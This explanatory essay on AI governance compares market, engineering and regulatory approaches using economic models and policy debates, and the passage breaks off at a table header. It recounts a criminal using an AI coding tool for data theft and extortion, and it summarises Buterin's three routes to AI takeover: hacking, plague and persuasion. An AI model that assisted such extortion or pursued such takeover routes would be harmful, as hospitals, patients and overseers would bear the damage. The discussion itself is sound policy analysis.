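# Markets, Technology or Regulation: The Debate over How to Govern AI, and Proposals for a Middle Path

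## Three ways of governing AI and what each relies on

AI governance is the effort to steer how people build, release and use artificial intelligence. It includes statutes, court rulings, the contracts companies sign, the tests engineers run and the safeguards they build into software. Much of the current debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the frontier developers that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A frontier model can draft a contract or repair a program, and criminals can use the same abilities.

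People who accept that AI systems carry risks disagree about how to contain them. Some rely mainly on commercial pressure, some look to better engineering, and some want binding rules, often before a model goes on sale. Politicians and academics are both divided on this. In September 2026, after several grim warnings from industry leaders, the Republican Speaker of the US House of Representatives, Mike Johnson, called on the leading AI companies to regulate themselves, while the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, wanted Congress to act at once, according to NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026).

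### Why a developer might take too little care

A user might ask a model for help breaking into a hospital's computers, and something similar has already happened. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal who used the company's coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including some in health care, and then threatened to publish it unless they paid ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. The criminal had the tool harvest passwords, choose which files to copy and calculate how much to demand. Anthropic closed the accounts and built a new screening tool after it discovered the operation, but the data had already been stolen.

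Such use may now be common. The security firm Semperis polled 1,200 IT and security professionals in 2026, and 84% of the ransomware victims among them said their attackers had used AI (CBS News, *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*, 2026). Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The figure is a rough guide at best, because Semperis sells protection against these attacks and victims cannot always know what tools an intruder used.

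Long before any break-in, the developer has to decide how much to spend on making its model refuse such requests and on spotting the people who make them. Suppose better safeguards would cost $10 million and prevent attacks that cost hospitals and patients $30 million, but the developer expects those attacks to cost it only $2 million in lost customers and damaged reputation. The developer would come out $8 million ahead without the safeguards, while hospitals and patients would lose three times what the safeguards would have cost.

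Economists call the hospital's loss an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. The parties to the transaction therefore have little reason to take it into account. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give the example of a 2018 recall of over 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault. A brake failure could hurt pedestrians as well as the car's owner, and the pedestrians had no part in the decision to buy it.

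Cyberattacks on hospitals harm patients, and the effects can reach neighbouring hospitals. Nearly 75% of ransomware attacks on US hospitals between 2016 and 2021 affected patient care in some way, according to *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack*, which also cites evidence of crowding in the emergency departments of nearby hospitals. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 316 distinct harms to patients, drawn from 59 published studies and from accounts that patients and staff posted on Reddit. It also cites reports that a 2024 attack in the United Kingdom led to 170 incidents of harm, through cancelled transfusions and operations, and to one confirmed death. These figures cover cyberattacks in general, whether or not AI played a part, but they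 show that the harm falls on patients, who were not customers of the attacker's software supplier.

Hidden information makes the problem worse. A business choosing between two models can easily compare price and speed, but it cannot easily learn which would help a burglar. Askell and colleagues compare the buyer to an airline passenger trying to judge the safety of aviation software. Regulators are not much better informed. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, points out that a researcher can buy a car or a medical device and take it apart, whereas what governments and most scientists know about frontier models is largely what the companies have chosen to disclose. The developer knows more than anyone else but may still misjudge its own product, because engineers cannot yet examine a neural network and predict what it will do in every situation.

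A company that holds a model back for more testing may lose customers to a competitor that does not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, lists this pressure among the reasons firms may spend too little on safety. But competition can also lead firms to spend more on it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that run chatbots on its model. The provider chooses how much to spend on safety training and bargains with each firm over a fee. The firms then add safety training of their own and compete for customers. Each firm's cost per unit of output is a + b/n^β, where n is the effective amount of safety data behind its chatbot, b is the cost of accidents that more data could prevent, β measures how fast extra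 data reduces that cost, and a is the cost that extra data does not reduce.

In this model, a firm that spends on safety lowers its own costs and wins business from its rivals, so competing firms generally spend more than would maximise their industry's total profit. The provider may spend too little, because its fees return only part of the value its safety work creates. Tsoy considers only lower-impact errors, such as unqualified legal advice, not catastrophes. The hospital would also fare badly in this model, because accidents matter to a firm only through lost reputation or regulatory penalties, and a patient who never dealt with the firm can do little to bring about either.

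All of this assumes that companies care only about profit. Askell and colleagues, who were at OpenAI when they wrote, make the same assumption but say they do not believe it. They use it as a worst case, because founders' and employees' other motives will usually favour more care.

### Prices, engineering and commands

The three approaches differ in the mechanism they trust to make developers careful, or to make carelessness less harmful.

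The market approach relies on prices and reputation. If customers shun a company whose model was used in a hospital break-in, the company has a reason to prevent another. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition of the expert review, acknowledges that over the longer term this could give developers stronger reasons for safety than short-term competition suggests. It also notes that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking.

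Advocates of the technological approach rely on better engineering. They want models that reliably refuse to help someone break into a hospital's network, monitors that catch users who get around the refusal, and tools that repair the network's security holes before anyone exploits them.

The regulatory approach relies on legal requirements backed by penalties. A legislature might require a developer to test its model for hacking ability before release, or forbid the release if the tests showed too great a risk.

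This way of dividing the subject is older than the AI debate. In the 1990s many people thought governments could not regulate the internet at all. Lawrence Lessig, then a law professor at Harvard, replied in *The Law of the Horse* (1999) that they were looking at only part of what regulates behaviour. He named four constraints: law, norms, markets and architecture. Law threatens punishment, and so do norms, but a community enforces them, as when people frown at someone who tells a racist joke. Markets constrain through price. Architecture is the physical world as people find it or have made it. A wall, for example, stops a snoop whether or not snooping is forbidden. On the internet, software constrains people in the same way, since a site that requires a password keeps strangers out without any need for police.

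Three of the four correspond closely to the approaches in the AI debate: law to commands, markets to prices, and architecture to engineering. The fourth, norms, has no matching approach, but norms appear in the market approach as reputation and in developers' voluntary safety promises.

Lessig's more useful point is that law can act directly or through the other three constraints. A legislature that wants people to smoke less can ban smoking, tax cigarettes, pay for advertisements that make smoking look bad, or require manufacturers to cut the nicotine. The ban is law acting directly. The tax acts through the market, the advertisements through norms, and the nicotine limit through the cigarette's design, or architecture. Lessig concluded that a regulator always has to choose among mixtures of the four, and that the right question is "Which mix is optimal?" Participants in the AI debate have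 added the prediction that one of the constraints will be strong enough to provide most of the control over AI.

### Two meanings of "market-based"

The smoking tax shows why the term "market-based" causes so much confusion. People who call an AI policy market-based may mean that government should leave companies alone and let customers and investors discipline them, as in Speaker Johnson's appeal to the companies. They may also mean that government should create an instrument that puts a price on risk. Compulsory insurance for AI developers, for example, would require a new and fairly intrusive law.

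Even a hands-off policy relies on some law because, as Lessig observed, markets depend on property and contract law. In practice, the approaches differ in who bears the hospital's loss. Under a pure hands-off policy, the hospital bears it unless the developer volunteers to cover it. Instruments that put a price on risk are meant to shift some of the actual or expected loss to the developer.

Taxes are the simplest of these tools. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, give the standard example of a factory that pollutes a river. The government taxes the pollution, which gives the factory a reason to take it into account. Liability does something similar through the courts, by making whoever caused the harm pay for it. Compulsory insurance adds an insurer, which must pay the claims and so has its own reason to ask about safeguards. *When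 Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), one of several recent works to treat insurance as a form of regulation, studies frontier AI and finds that insurers are unlikely to take on this role by default and that policymakers would need to impose a carefully designed mandate.

With tradable permits, the government caps the total amount of a harmful activity, issues permits that add up to the cap and lets companies trade them, so that the companies that can cut back most cheaply do so. Such permits helped reduce air pollution, and *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes a version for AI, though it aims for efficiency and sustainability rather than safety. Regulators must be able to measure the activity that permits cover, as they can with pollution from a chimney, and there is no agreed unit for the chance that a model will help someone attack a hospital.

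Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue for governing AI through insurance, auditing, purchasing requirements and investors' background checks. They express the value of an AI project to an investor as RAV = E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) measures how widely the return might vary, and λ is how much the investor dislikes that uncertainty. An investor who dislikes uncertainty will therefore value a volatile project less, even if its average return is good, and a developer that can show its product is predictable will raise money more easily. But E(X) is a private return, which, as Tomei and colleagues acknowledge, leaves out externalities unless someone deliberately includes them. A liability law would include them, because investors have to account for harm to others if a court can make the developer pay for it. Tomei and colleagues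 do not claim that market forces alone can protect the public, and they want their mechanisms to work alongside regulation.

### Technology in place of rules, and technology that carries them out

One hope is that technology can take the place of rules. Bryan and Teodoridis suggest that companies trying to sell better coding assistants may develop more controllable models as a by-product, even if none of them is thinking about safety. They add that a legal limit on the size of models, meant to prevent danger, might block research that would make large models easier to understand. Anyone persuaded by this has a reason to delay rules and let engineers continue their work.

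Technology can also be used to enforce a law. Lessig imagined a statute requiring every web browser to offer a "kids mode" that would tell sites the user was a child, and requiring sites to block adult material when they received the signal. Under a similar plan from Hadfield, developers would register their most advanced AI models with the government, and commercial buyers would have to check the registration, perhaps automatically each time their software called on the model. If officials found a serious danger, they could quickly halt the model's deployment by suspending its registration.

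A monitor that detects attempts to attack hospital networks could be voluntary or required by law. If it were voluntary, the developer could switch it off when it proved expensive or annoyed paying users, whereas a statute could be written so that removing it needed permission. Evidence that the monitor works therefore does not settle whether the law should require it.

### The legal vocabulary

Legislators can set advance rules to prevent harm, such as duties to test a model, obtain a licence or wait for approval. They can also impose liability, the legal duty to pay for harm after it occurs, which has two main forms. Under negligence, the developer pays only if it took too little care, so the hospital's lawyers would have to show that a reasonable company would have done more. Under strict liability, the developer pays however careful it was, and the lawyers would argue mainly about whether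 the model caused the damage. Bryan and Teodoridis mention another option, which is to let a product onto the market and order its withdrawal if it turns out to be dangerous.

A technical standard is an agreed written specification of how to build, test or manage something. Companies can usually ignore one until a statute, a contract or a court gives it legal force. A disclosure law requires developers to publish or report information, such as safety plans and incidents, but does not prescribe how they build their models. Under Hadfield's register, which is a form of disclosure, a developer would tell the government, in confidence, how much computing power and data it had used, what tests it had run and what risks it knew of, but would not have to meet any particular safety standard.

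The United States is also debating whether the federal government or the states should make the rules. The Trump administration wants federal AI rules to override state laws, which is called preemption. Representative Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, argues that companies cannot survive under 50 different state frameworks, NPR reports. Many Democrats and some Republicans want to keep the states free to act. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, a research and advocacy group, fears that a broad federal ban on state AI laws would lead to no action at all. His worry makes sense if Congress removes the state laws first and then fails to agree on replacements.

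### Combining the approaches

Hardly anyone in this debate wants to rely on only one mechanism. Bryan and Teodoridis are wary of regulation, but they accept advance restrictions for harms that are specific, foreseeable and preventable, and generally prefer liability for the rest. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose companies depend on selling AI and spend heavily on engineering it, have backed the idea of independent watchdogs that could assess how the companies develop it.

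Older industries also rely on a mix of approaches. Drug companies, for example, gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not abandon safety to do so. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, industry self-regulation, liability and market forces have together made these companies bear more of the cost of their failures. This explanation leaves open how much each contributed, which is what the AI camps are arguing about. People who think a court could trace the hospital's loss to a particular model will tend to favor liability, while those who think it could not, or that the damages would exceed what the developer could pay, will want regulation that applies before the model is released.

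## The case for leaving AI safety to markets

### Innovation without permission

The best-known defence of the market approach, *Permissionless Innovation* (Thierer, 2016), predates ChatGPT. Adam Thierer, then at the free-market Mercatus Center, argues that experiments with new technology should be legal by default, without officials' prior approval, and that society can deal with problems if they develop. In his view, anyone who wants to restrict an invention in advance has to make a compelling case that it will do serious harm. Thierer now works at the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, and has taken the same argument to Congress in the debate over AI.

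He contrasts this with the precautionary principle, which he defines as the belief that society should hold back inventions until their developers can prove they will cause no harm. Hardly any invention could meet that standard, and a duty to test a model before release does not require developers to meet it. A 2017 post on the Technology Liberation Front, a blog sympathetic to Thierer's view, admits that the principle has many versions and is often less rigid than its critics suggest. According to the Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, the researchers Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir complain that some policymakers in the United States and Britain treat precaution in technology as little better than luddism.

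The main disagreement is about who has to produce evidence of a model's risks. When nobody knows whether a new model could help a criminal break into a hospital's network, Thierer's default allows the developer to release it, while a precautionary default requires the developer to find out first. The choice of default matters a great deal for AI because there is usually little evidence about a new model when it is released.

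### Why advocates trust markets and existing law

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), makes the broadest case in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which calls the market a "discovery machine". He relies on the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that no central planner can gather all the knowledge scattered among buyers and sellers. For example, a bank that uses a chatbot learns where the chatbot misleads customers, and a clinic learns where its chatbot misreads doctors' notes. An agency writing rules in advance would know little of this, and its knowledge would soon be out of date.

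In *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence*, Thierer (2023) adds that law moves too slowly, which scholars call the pacing problem. At the time, US agencies were already behind on plans required by earlier AI laws and executive orders, and major technology bills had failed in Congress despite wide support. He prefers "soft law", such as voluntary standards and professional codes that people can revise as they learn, with the courts and existing regulators as a backstop.

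Hayek's point about scattered knowledge fits some AI risks better than others. Knowledge of how a chatbot fails at work is spread among its users, but mostly developers know whether a frontier model can exploit flaws in hospital software, and prices cannot reflect a danger that buyers have never heard of.

Advocates also expect customers to punish bad products. In Andreessen's account, a seller who loses customers either changes or leaves the market. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* makes a similar claim about investors. The firm's funds last 10 to 20 years, so it wants to own companies whose products people will still trust at the end of that time. Some evidence suggests that buyers' fears do influence AI companies. Tomei and colleagues note that providers have kept up their sales by offering unlimited indemnities, or promises to cover a customer's losses, though these don't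 protect people who aren't customers.

Advocates rely on existing laws to deal with deliberate wrongdoing. A person who uses AI to commit fraud has still committed fraud, as a16z points out, and civil-rights law still applies to a company whose hiring software discriminates. Thierer (2025), in testimony for the House hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, quotes the Massachusetts attorney general's office, which had confirmed that the state's consumer-protection, anti-discrimination and data-security laws cover AI. His earlier study also points to product recalls and lawsuits. This approach leaves harmless uses alone and does not require legislators to agree on a definition of AI first.

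Liability is less reliable when one person misuses another's product. Someone who uses an AI model to attack a hospital can be prosecuted if the police find them, but the model's developer usually owes damages only if it was negligent. a16z wants judges in negligence cases to consider whether a defendant took precautions that were good practice for a company of its size. A small developer might then satisfy the court with weaker safeguards than a large one, even if its model could do just as much damage.

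Supporters of this view also argue that early rules protect the companies that are already largest. Both a16z and Thierer quote former White House technology official Jennifer Pahlka's remark that "paperwork favors the powerful". A company like Google can hire a department to fill in the forms, while a startup may have to take engineers off their work. Marar (2026), in *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks*, warns that state rules will pile up and curb competition. When Thierer testified in September 2025, more than 1,000 AI-related bills were pending across the country, over 130 of them in New York.

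Andreessen suspects that some supporters of regulation want this result. He compares the situation to Prohibition, the US ban on alcohol in the 1920s (Fortune, 2023). Devout Baptists supported the ban because they believed alcohol was ruining the country, while bootleggers stood to get rich by selling it illegally. He argues that people with sincere fears about AI similarly give cover to companies that want to shut out competitors. His colleague Colin McCune made the same accusation against advocacy groups in a16z's *The Precautionary Empire* (2025).

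The comparison may explain why a company supports a rule, but it does not show whether the rule would prevent harm. It also applies to a16z, whose startups would gain from lighter regulation. Legislators can address much of the complaint about paperwork by exempting smaller developers or weaker models, as a16z itself recommends for disclosure requirements.

Finally, advocates argue that delaying AI would deprive society of its benefits. Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its economic value, while the rest goes to everyone else. If that holds for AI, a rule that delays a useful medical system by a year harms patients far more than it harms the developer. Andreessen even calls preventing AI that would have saved lives a form of murder. But Nordhaus's finding also weakens the case for relying on markets to supply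 enough safety. A developer that invented a better way to stop misuse would presumably capture only a small share of the benefit too, and so would have too little reason to pay for the research.

These free-market advocates now want Congress to pass a law. Thierer wants it to stop the states from regulating frontier models and give the job to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that works on AI testing and standards. He would also consider new transparency or liability rules. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute after the midterm elections, argues that Congress has a chance to pass light-touch rules because anything heavier would have to survive a presidential veto. But the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism*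 (2026) attacks a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI as a plan for comprehensive government control of advanced computing.

### How buyers and investors can demand safety

Customers' concerns about AI make people safer only if engineers act on them. Tomei and colleagues describe four ways this can happen: insurance, auditing, procurement and investors' due diligence. They intend these to supplement regulation rather than replace it.

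Insurers can use premiums to encourage safety. When they raised prices for commercial buildings in disaster-prone areas, some owners put on new roofs to get better terms, and AI developers might respond in the same way. Auditing has an outsider check a company's claims. During the Covid-19 pandemic, when millions of people came to depend on Zoom, the company came under scrutiny for weak encryption. It hired the security firms Trail of Bits and NCC Group to examine its systems, and then strengthened the encryption.

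Organised buyers can use procurement contracts to require safety work from AI developers. Suppose a chain of hospitals wants an AI system to summarise patient records. It could require bidders to hire outsiders to try to extract patients' data from the system, and to fix any weaknesses the outsiders find. A developer that wants the contract would have to assign engineers to this work. If its other customers use the same model, they get the improvement too, and rival developers may have to match it to win the next contract.

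Large buyers already influence their suppliers in this way. The US military, with a budget of $916 billion, sets requirements for products from design through testing to delivery. Its cybersecurity certification scheme has three levels, from basic protection to defences against advanced threats, and suppliers must prove they comply. In the private sector, Walmart and Apple impose standards for product quality and working conditions on factories around the world.

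The method depends on buyers knowing what to ask for, and Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that AI still lacks the widely accepted safety measures that such contracts would need. They also accept that demanding requirements can keep smaller suppliers out, a complaint a16z also makes about regulation. Some of their best evidence comes from the Pentagon, whose purchasing conditions are federal regulations, so that evidence supports well-enforced public rules as much as it supports markets.

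Before investors commit money, they carry out due diligence, which means examining a company's finances, legal position, operations, technology and market. At an AI company, they might ask to see test results and a log of past security incidents. If there is no log, they can offer a lower price or insist that the company start one before they pay. Founders who expect investors to ask for a log have a reason to start one earlier.

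Whether investors ask at all may depend on their mood. Tomei and colleagues' formula for the value of an AI project, described earlier, includes a term λ for how much an investor dislikes uncertainty. They let this term vary with what the investor does not know:

λ(I) = λ₀ · e^(sI)

Here, I is the gap between what the company knows and what the investor knows, λ₀ is the investor's aversion to uncertainty when there is no gap, and s describes how that aversion changes with the gap. If s is 0.5, a gap of 1 makes the investor about 65% more averse to uncertainty, and secrecy costs the company money. If s is −0.5, the same gap makes the investor about 39% less averse, and secrecy benefits the company financially. These values are illustrative. Tomei and colleagues associate a negative s with overconfidence and observe that investors tolerate more risk when a technology is in fashion. So investors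 may ask the fewest questions during an AI boom, when developers are building fastest.

They propose standard disclosure, including how much computing power a developer spends on safety work each quarter. a16z also favours a national disclosure standard, but its list covers items such as who built a model, what languages it supports and its terms of service. A hospital could not learn from that list whether the system leaks patient records.

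Tomei and colleagues' main example of investor pressure is the oil company BP. In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon disaster released about 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. BP paid $65 billion in clean-up costs and legal settlements, and its market value fell by 55%. Tomei and colleagues credit investors with then pushing BP to disclose its risks more fully and improve its safety practices. But investors' checks had not prevented the spill, and investors cared so much afterwards partly because the law made BP pay. BP could also afford the bill, which would have bankrupted a smaller company.

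### Harm to people who are not customers

Carbon emissions harm outsiders, but the electricity that causes them costs the developer money, so the developer has a selfish reason to cut them. *AI Cap-and-Trade* reports that Google cut its emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold, yet emissions from AI as a whole kept rising because people used it so much more. The market made AI much more efficient without solving the outsiders' problem. When a criminal uses a model against a hospital, the developer bears no comparable cost, so it has even less financial reason to prevent the harm.

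a16z replies that AI strengthens defenders as well as attackers and so creates no additional risk overall. The two effects need not cancel out. An attacker can look for the one hospital that still runs old software, whereas protecting patients everywhere means getting every hospital to install the new defences. a16z also expects AI to let people with minimal technical skill attack critical infrastructure, which it regards today as the work of sophisticated groups.

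A better reply is that the victims can sue, and a16z wants states to keep hearing injury claims. If lawsuits worked well, they would largely meet the objection. But the patients' protection would come from the court's power to order payment, so the reply amounts to an argument for liability law.

Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, argue that private governance needs public support. Insurers cannot price AI risk until the law settles who is responsible for harm. Voluntary standards bind only the companies that accept them, so a careless company can undercut a careful one, whereas a government can set a minimum for everybody. Hadfield and Freedman also object that companies left to regulate themselves choose which risks the rest of society will run. Even the sympathetic Technology Liberation Front post concedes that technological harm has no widely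 shared definition. Hadfield and Freedman think people who answer to voters should settle on one.

They do credit private bodies with successes. American railway companies, for example, agreed on standard time zones and track gauges among themselves. But every railway gained when its trains could run on its neighbours' tracks, whereas an AI developer gains much less from protecting a hospital that is not its customer. Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that government would license to assess AI developers. The essay recommends IVOs, so it is partly an argument for Fathom's own proposal, but its criticisms of self-regulation would hold even if IVOs were a bad idea.

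### Disasters too rare to learn from

Permissionless innovation depends on learning from mistakes. Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation* quotes Thierer's observation that planes, trains and cars were all dangerous at first and became safer only through trial and error "driven by failures". This works only if failures are common enough to learn from and small enough for society to survive.

Suppose a careless AI developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year and a careful one has a 0.1% chance. The careless developer would have about a 90% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, and the careful one about 99%. If a customer initially thought a company was equally likely to be careless or careful, ten clean years would make them only about 52% sure that it was careful. Customers would therefore struggle to tell which developers to reward for being careful.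 Long-term investors would not help much either, since a ten-year fund that backed the careless developer would have about a 90% chance of closing before a catastrophe happened.

In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen denies that some of the feared disasters are possible. He describes AI as a computer program that people own and control, not a killer robot that will spring to life. Even if he is right, people can still use a program they control to do something terrible.

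Thierer takes the problem more seriously and accepts precaution where a technology threatens harm that is tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. He says governments rightly restrict private ownership of uranium and bazookas, for example. He generally rejects precaution where the harm is improbable or its timing unclear. These criteria conflict in the case of an AI-assisted pandemic, which would be catastrophic and irreversible but might also be unlikely, and nobody could say when it would happen. Thierer would settle hard cases by weighing costs against benefits, but that requires an estimate of the probability, and there are no past cases from which to calculate one.

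Andreessen also warns that precautions create dangers of their own. His favourite example is nuclear power, which he thinks excessive caution kept from replacing dirtier sources of energy. He has a point, and people tend to overlook the harm caused by not having a technology. But this is a reason to compare the risks of acting with the risks of waiting, and a developer deciding when to release a model has no particular incentive to make that comparison on the public's behalf.

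The leading advocates of markets already accept that government has a role in addressing catastrophic risks before any harm occurs. Thierer conceded in 2023 that some further advance rules might eventually become necessary, and by 2025 he wanted CAISI to oversee the safety of frontier models, with more authority and funding if Congress chose. a16z suggests that a federal office test whether models could assist chemical, biological or nuclear attacks or evade human control, but it does not propose letting the office block the release of a model that fails.

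## The case for relying on technical progress

Closing a security hole in a hospital's software protects patients even if attackers don't fear prison and the software's maker doesn't fear losing customers. Protection that doesn't depend on punishment or competition would be a great advantage against dangers too rare for markets to learn from.

Supporters of this approach make three claims. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, treats AI safety largely as an engineering problem that careful developers can solve. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants inventors to build defences faster than others build weapons. The economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argue that faster technological growth usually lowers the long-run risk of human extinction. Each claim needs its own evidence, since progress on defences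 such as air filters would not ensure that people can control AI models.

### Safety as an engineering problem

Much of the engineering work concerns alignment, or making a model pursue the goals its developers intend. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they test its safeguards and how clearly they can see what is happening inside it. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He also wants legislation, but he thinks safety comes mostly from good engineering.

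AI may also do much of the research. Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to speed up progress dramatically and believes that alignment is solvable. *The Checklist*, an essay on Anthropic's safety strategy, makes staying close to the frontier a top priority for a developer, subject to safety constraints, because researchers need access to the most advanced models to study them. It also calls for developers to have largely aligned the early systems by the time those systems can automate large parts of research. A company that hands its safety research to an untrustworthy model cannot trust the results. But if every safety-minded company has to stay near the frontier, each gives the others a reason to move faster.

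By late 2026 some of the people in charge of this engineering doubted that it would be ready in time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on developers to slow the improvement of their models so that harm prevention could keep up. In a statement quoted in Robin Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026), OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said he believed no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, goes further in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, even with AI helping the research. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, with hardly any argument, that things will go well if everyone does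 their job.

Nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces danger. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) shows how much depends on that rate. He models a lab that divides its computing power among serving customers, capabilities research, and safety research. He measures the knowledge gained from safety research by how many times it halves the monthly chance of humans losing control of AI.

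In Gan's main scenario, the final model without protection would be about 57 times as dangerous as the regulator's ceiling allows, so the lab must halve the danger about 5.8 times. If the lab devotes all its computing power to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. The regulator allows 30 months in total, including the 18 that development would take at full speed. If safety research were only half as productive as Gan assumes, the halvings alone would take more than 34 months, and no plan could meet both the danger ceiling and the deadline.

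When safety research is productive enough, doing it first greatly reduces the risk. In this scenario, a lab that did intensive safety research and then developed its models at the normal pace would face an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. Gan took his inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgments, so these percentages are not forecasts. But they show that someone can be confident that engineers will solve alignment without knowing whether they need one extra year or ten.

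### Defence that outpaces attack

Buterin's strategy is defensive acceleration, or d/acc, a term he coined in a 2023 essay that replied to Andreessen's manifesto, according to Big Think. The name plays on "e/acc", or effective accelerationism, an online movement whose overriding goal is to speed up more or less all technology. Buterin instead wants to speed up the technologies that protect people relative to those that can harm them, so that, for example, vaccine factories are ready before it becomes cheap to engineer a virus.

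The "d" also stands for "decentralized" and "democratic". In *d/acc*, a follow-up essay, Buterin (2025) warns that a central authority can be dangerous too. His examples include the World Health Organization, which he says took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. But he also thinks that spreading powerful technology without strengthening defences risks either catastrophe or the rise of a strongman who offers protection. He objects to slowing technology as a long-term plan because it delays large benefits and rewards whoever cheats.

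Buterin lists three ways an AI could take over the world. It could hack computers, create a plague, or persuade people to trust it or to distrust one another. Each calls for a different kind of defence.

He recommends defending against hacking with formal verification, in which programmers prove mathematically that code meets its specification, and sandboxing, which runs a program in a sealed-off part of the computer. A hospital that used both would have fewer software flaws for an attacker's AI to find, and an intruder who found one could do less damage.

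He describes his plan for pandemics through a story set in 2042. Wastewater monitoring has already helped stop two outbreaks. When a new virus appears, people download an update that lets their pocket air testers recognise it. Air filters in most buildings have already slowed its spread, and about 60% of people put on a mask when the tester beeps or stay at home when they test positive. That is enough to bring the average number of people each patient infects below one, and the outbreak dies away within two months. The filters would have worked equally well on a natural or an engineered virus.

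On information, he points to prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices indicate how likely those events are, and to Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add context to misleading posts.

It is hard to say which technologies count as defensive. "Defensive of who, from what?" the economist Glen Weyl asked Big Think. The scientist Michael Nielsen points out in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) that many countries have described their nuclear weapons as defensive, and that a group could kill people by withholding a vaccine. AI tools that find flaws in hospital software are also hard to classify, since a technician can use the results to repair the software and a criminal can use them to break in.

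Nielsen is more worried about what he calls "recipes for ruin", technologies that could destroy civilisation and would be trivial to make once someone knew how. He thinks ignorance is probably the only protection against them. He finds d/acc very sensible if no such recipes exist. But if they do, better defences would not be enough, and d/acc includes no method for avoiding their discovery. Faster research could even lead people to discover them sooner.

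### Why faster growth might be safer

The boldest claim is that faster AI progress itself protects people. James Pethokoukis, who writes the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, suggests in *AI acceleration* (2025) that slowing AI may be the biggest risk. He relies on *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), which expresses the idea mathematically.

Their starting point is the hazard rate, δ, the chance in a given year that humanity suffers a catastrophe from which it never recovers. The probability of surviving until time t is

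S(t) = e^(−∫₀ᵗ δ(s) ds)

The integral adds up the hazard over time, so survival depends on both how dangerous each year is and how many dangerous years there are. Suppose humanity faces twenty years with a hazard of 0.5% a year, after which new technology makes the world safe. Its chance of surviving all twenty is 0.995^20, or about 90.5%, so the total risk is about 9.5%. If faster progress gets humanity through the same stages in ten years, the total risk falls to about 4.9%, even though each year is just as dangerous.

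In the simplest version of the model, the hazard, or annual chance of catastrophe, depends only on the level of technology. Doubling the speed of progress halves the time spent at each level and so halves the accumulated hazard. Stopping forever is the worst choice, since a world that stopped at a hazard of 0.5% would have about a 92% chance of catastrophe within 500 years. If the hazard never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that faster progress either helps or makes no difference.

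They also explain why the hazard might fall. In a fuller version, society can consume A, the most its technology allows, or give up some consumption for safety and keep a fraction x. The hazard is

δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

where δ̄ is a constant, α measures how strongly technology raises the danger and β how strongly sacrifices reduce it. A poor society gains a lot from each extra bit of consumption, so at first it sacrifices nothing, and the hazard rises with technology. As people grow richer, further consumption adds less to their well-being and they have more to lose, so they give up more of it for safety. If the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough, the hazard eventually falls towards zero and long-term survival becomes possible. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern in which pollution grows with industry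 and later declines.

In their illustrative simulation, the hazard is about 0.1% today and humanity has about a 65% chance of long-term survival. Leaping ten years ahead raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

### When speed adds to the danger

This changes if the danger comes from developing new technology. A nuclear arsenal is dangerous for as long as it exists, which economists call state risk. Training a model with unknown abilities creates transition risk, which comes from taking the step itself, so taking it sooner does not avoid it. To cover both, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard depend on the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. Doubling the speed doubles the yearly hazard if ζ is 1 and quadruples it if ζ is 2.

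| Speed | Effect on the yearly hazard | Dangerous years | Yearly hazard | Total risk |
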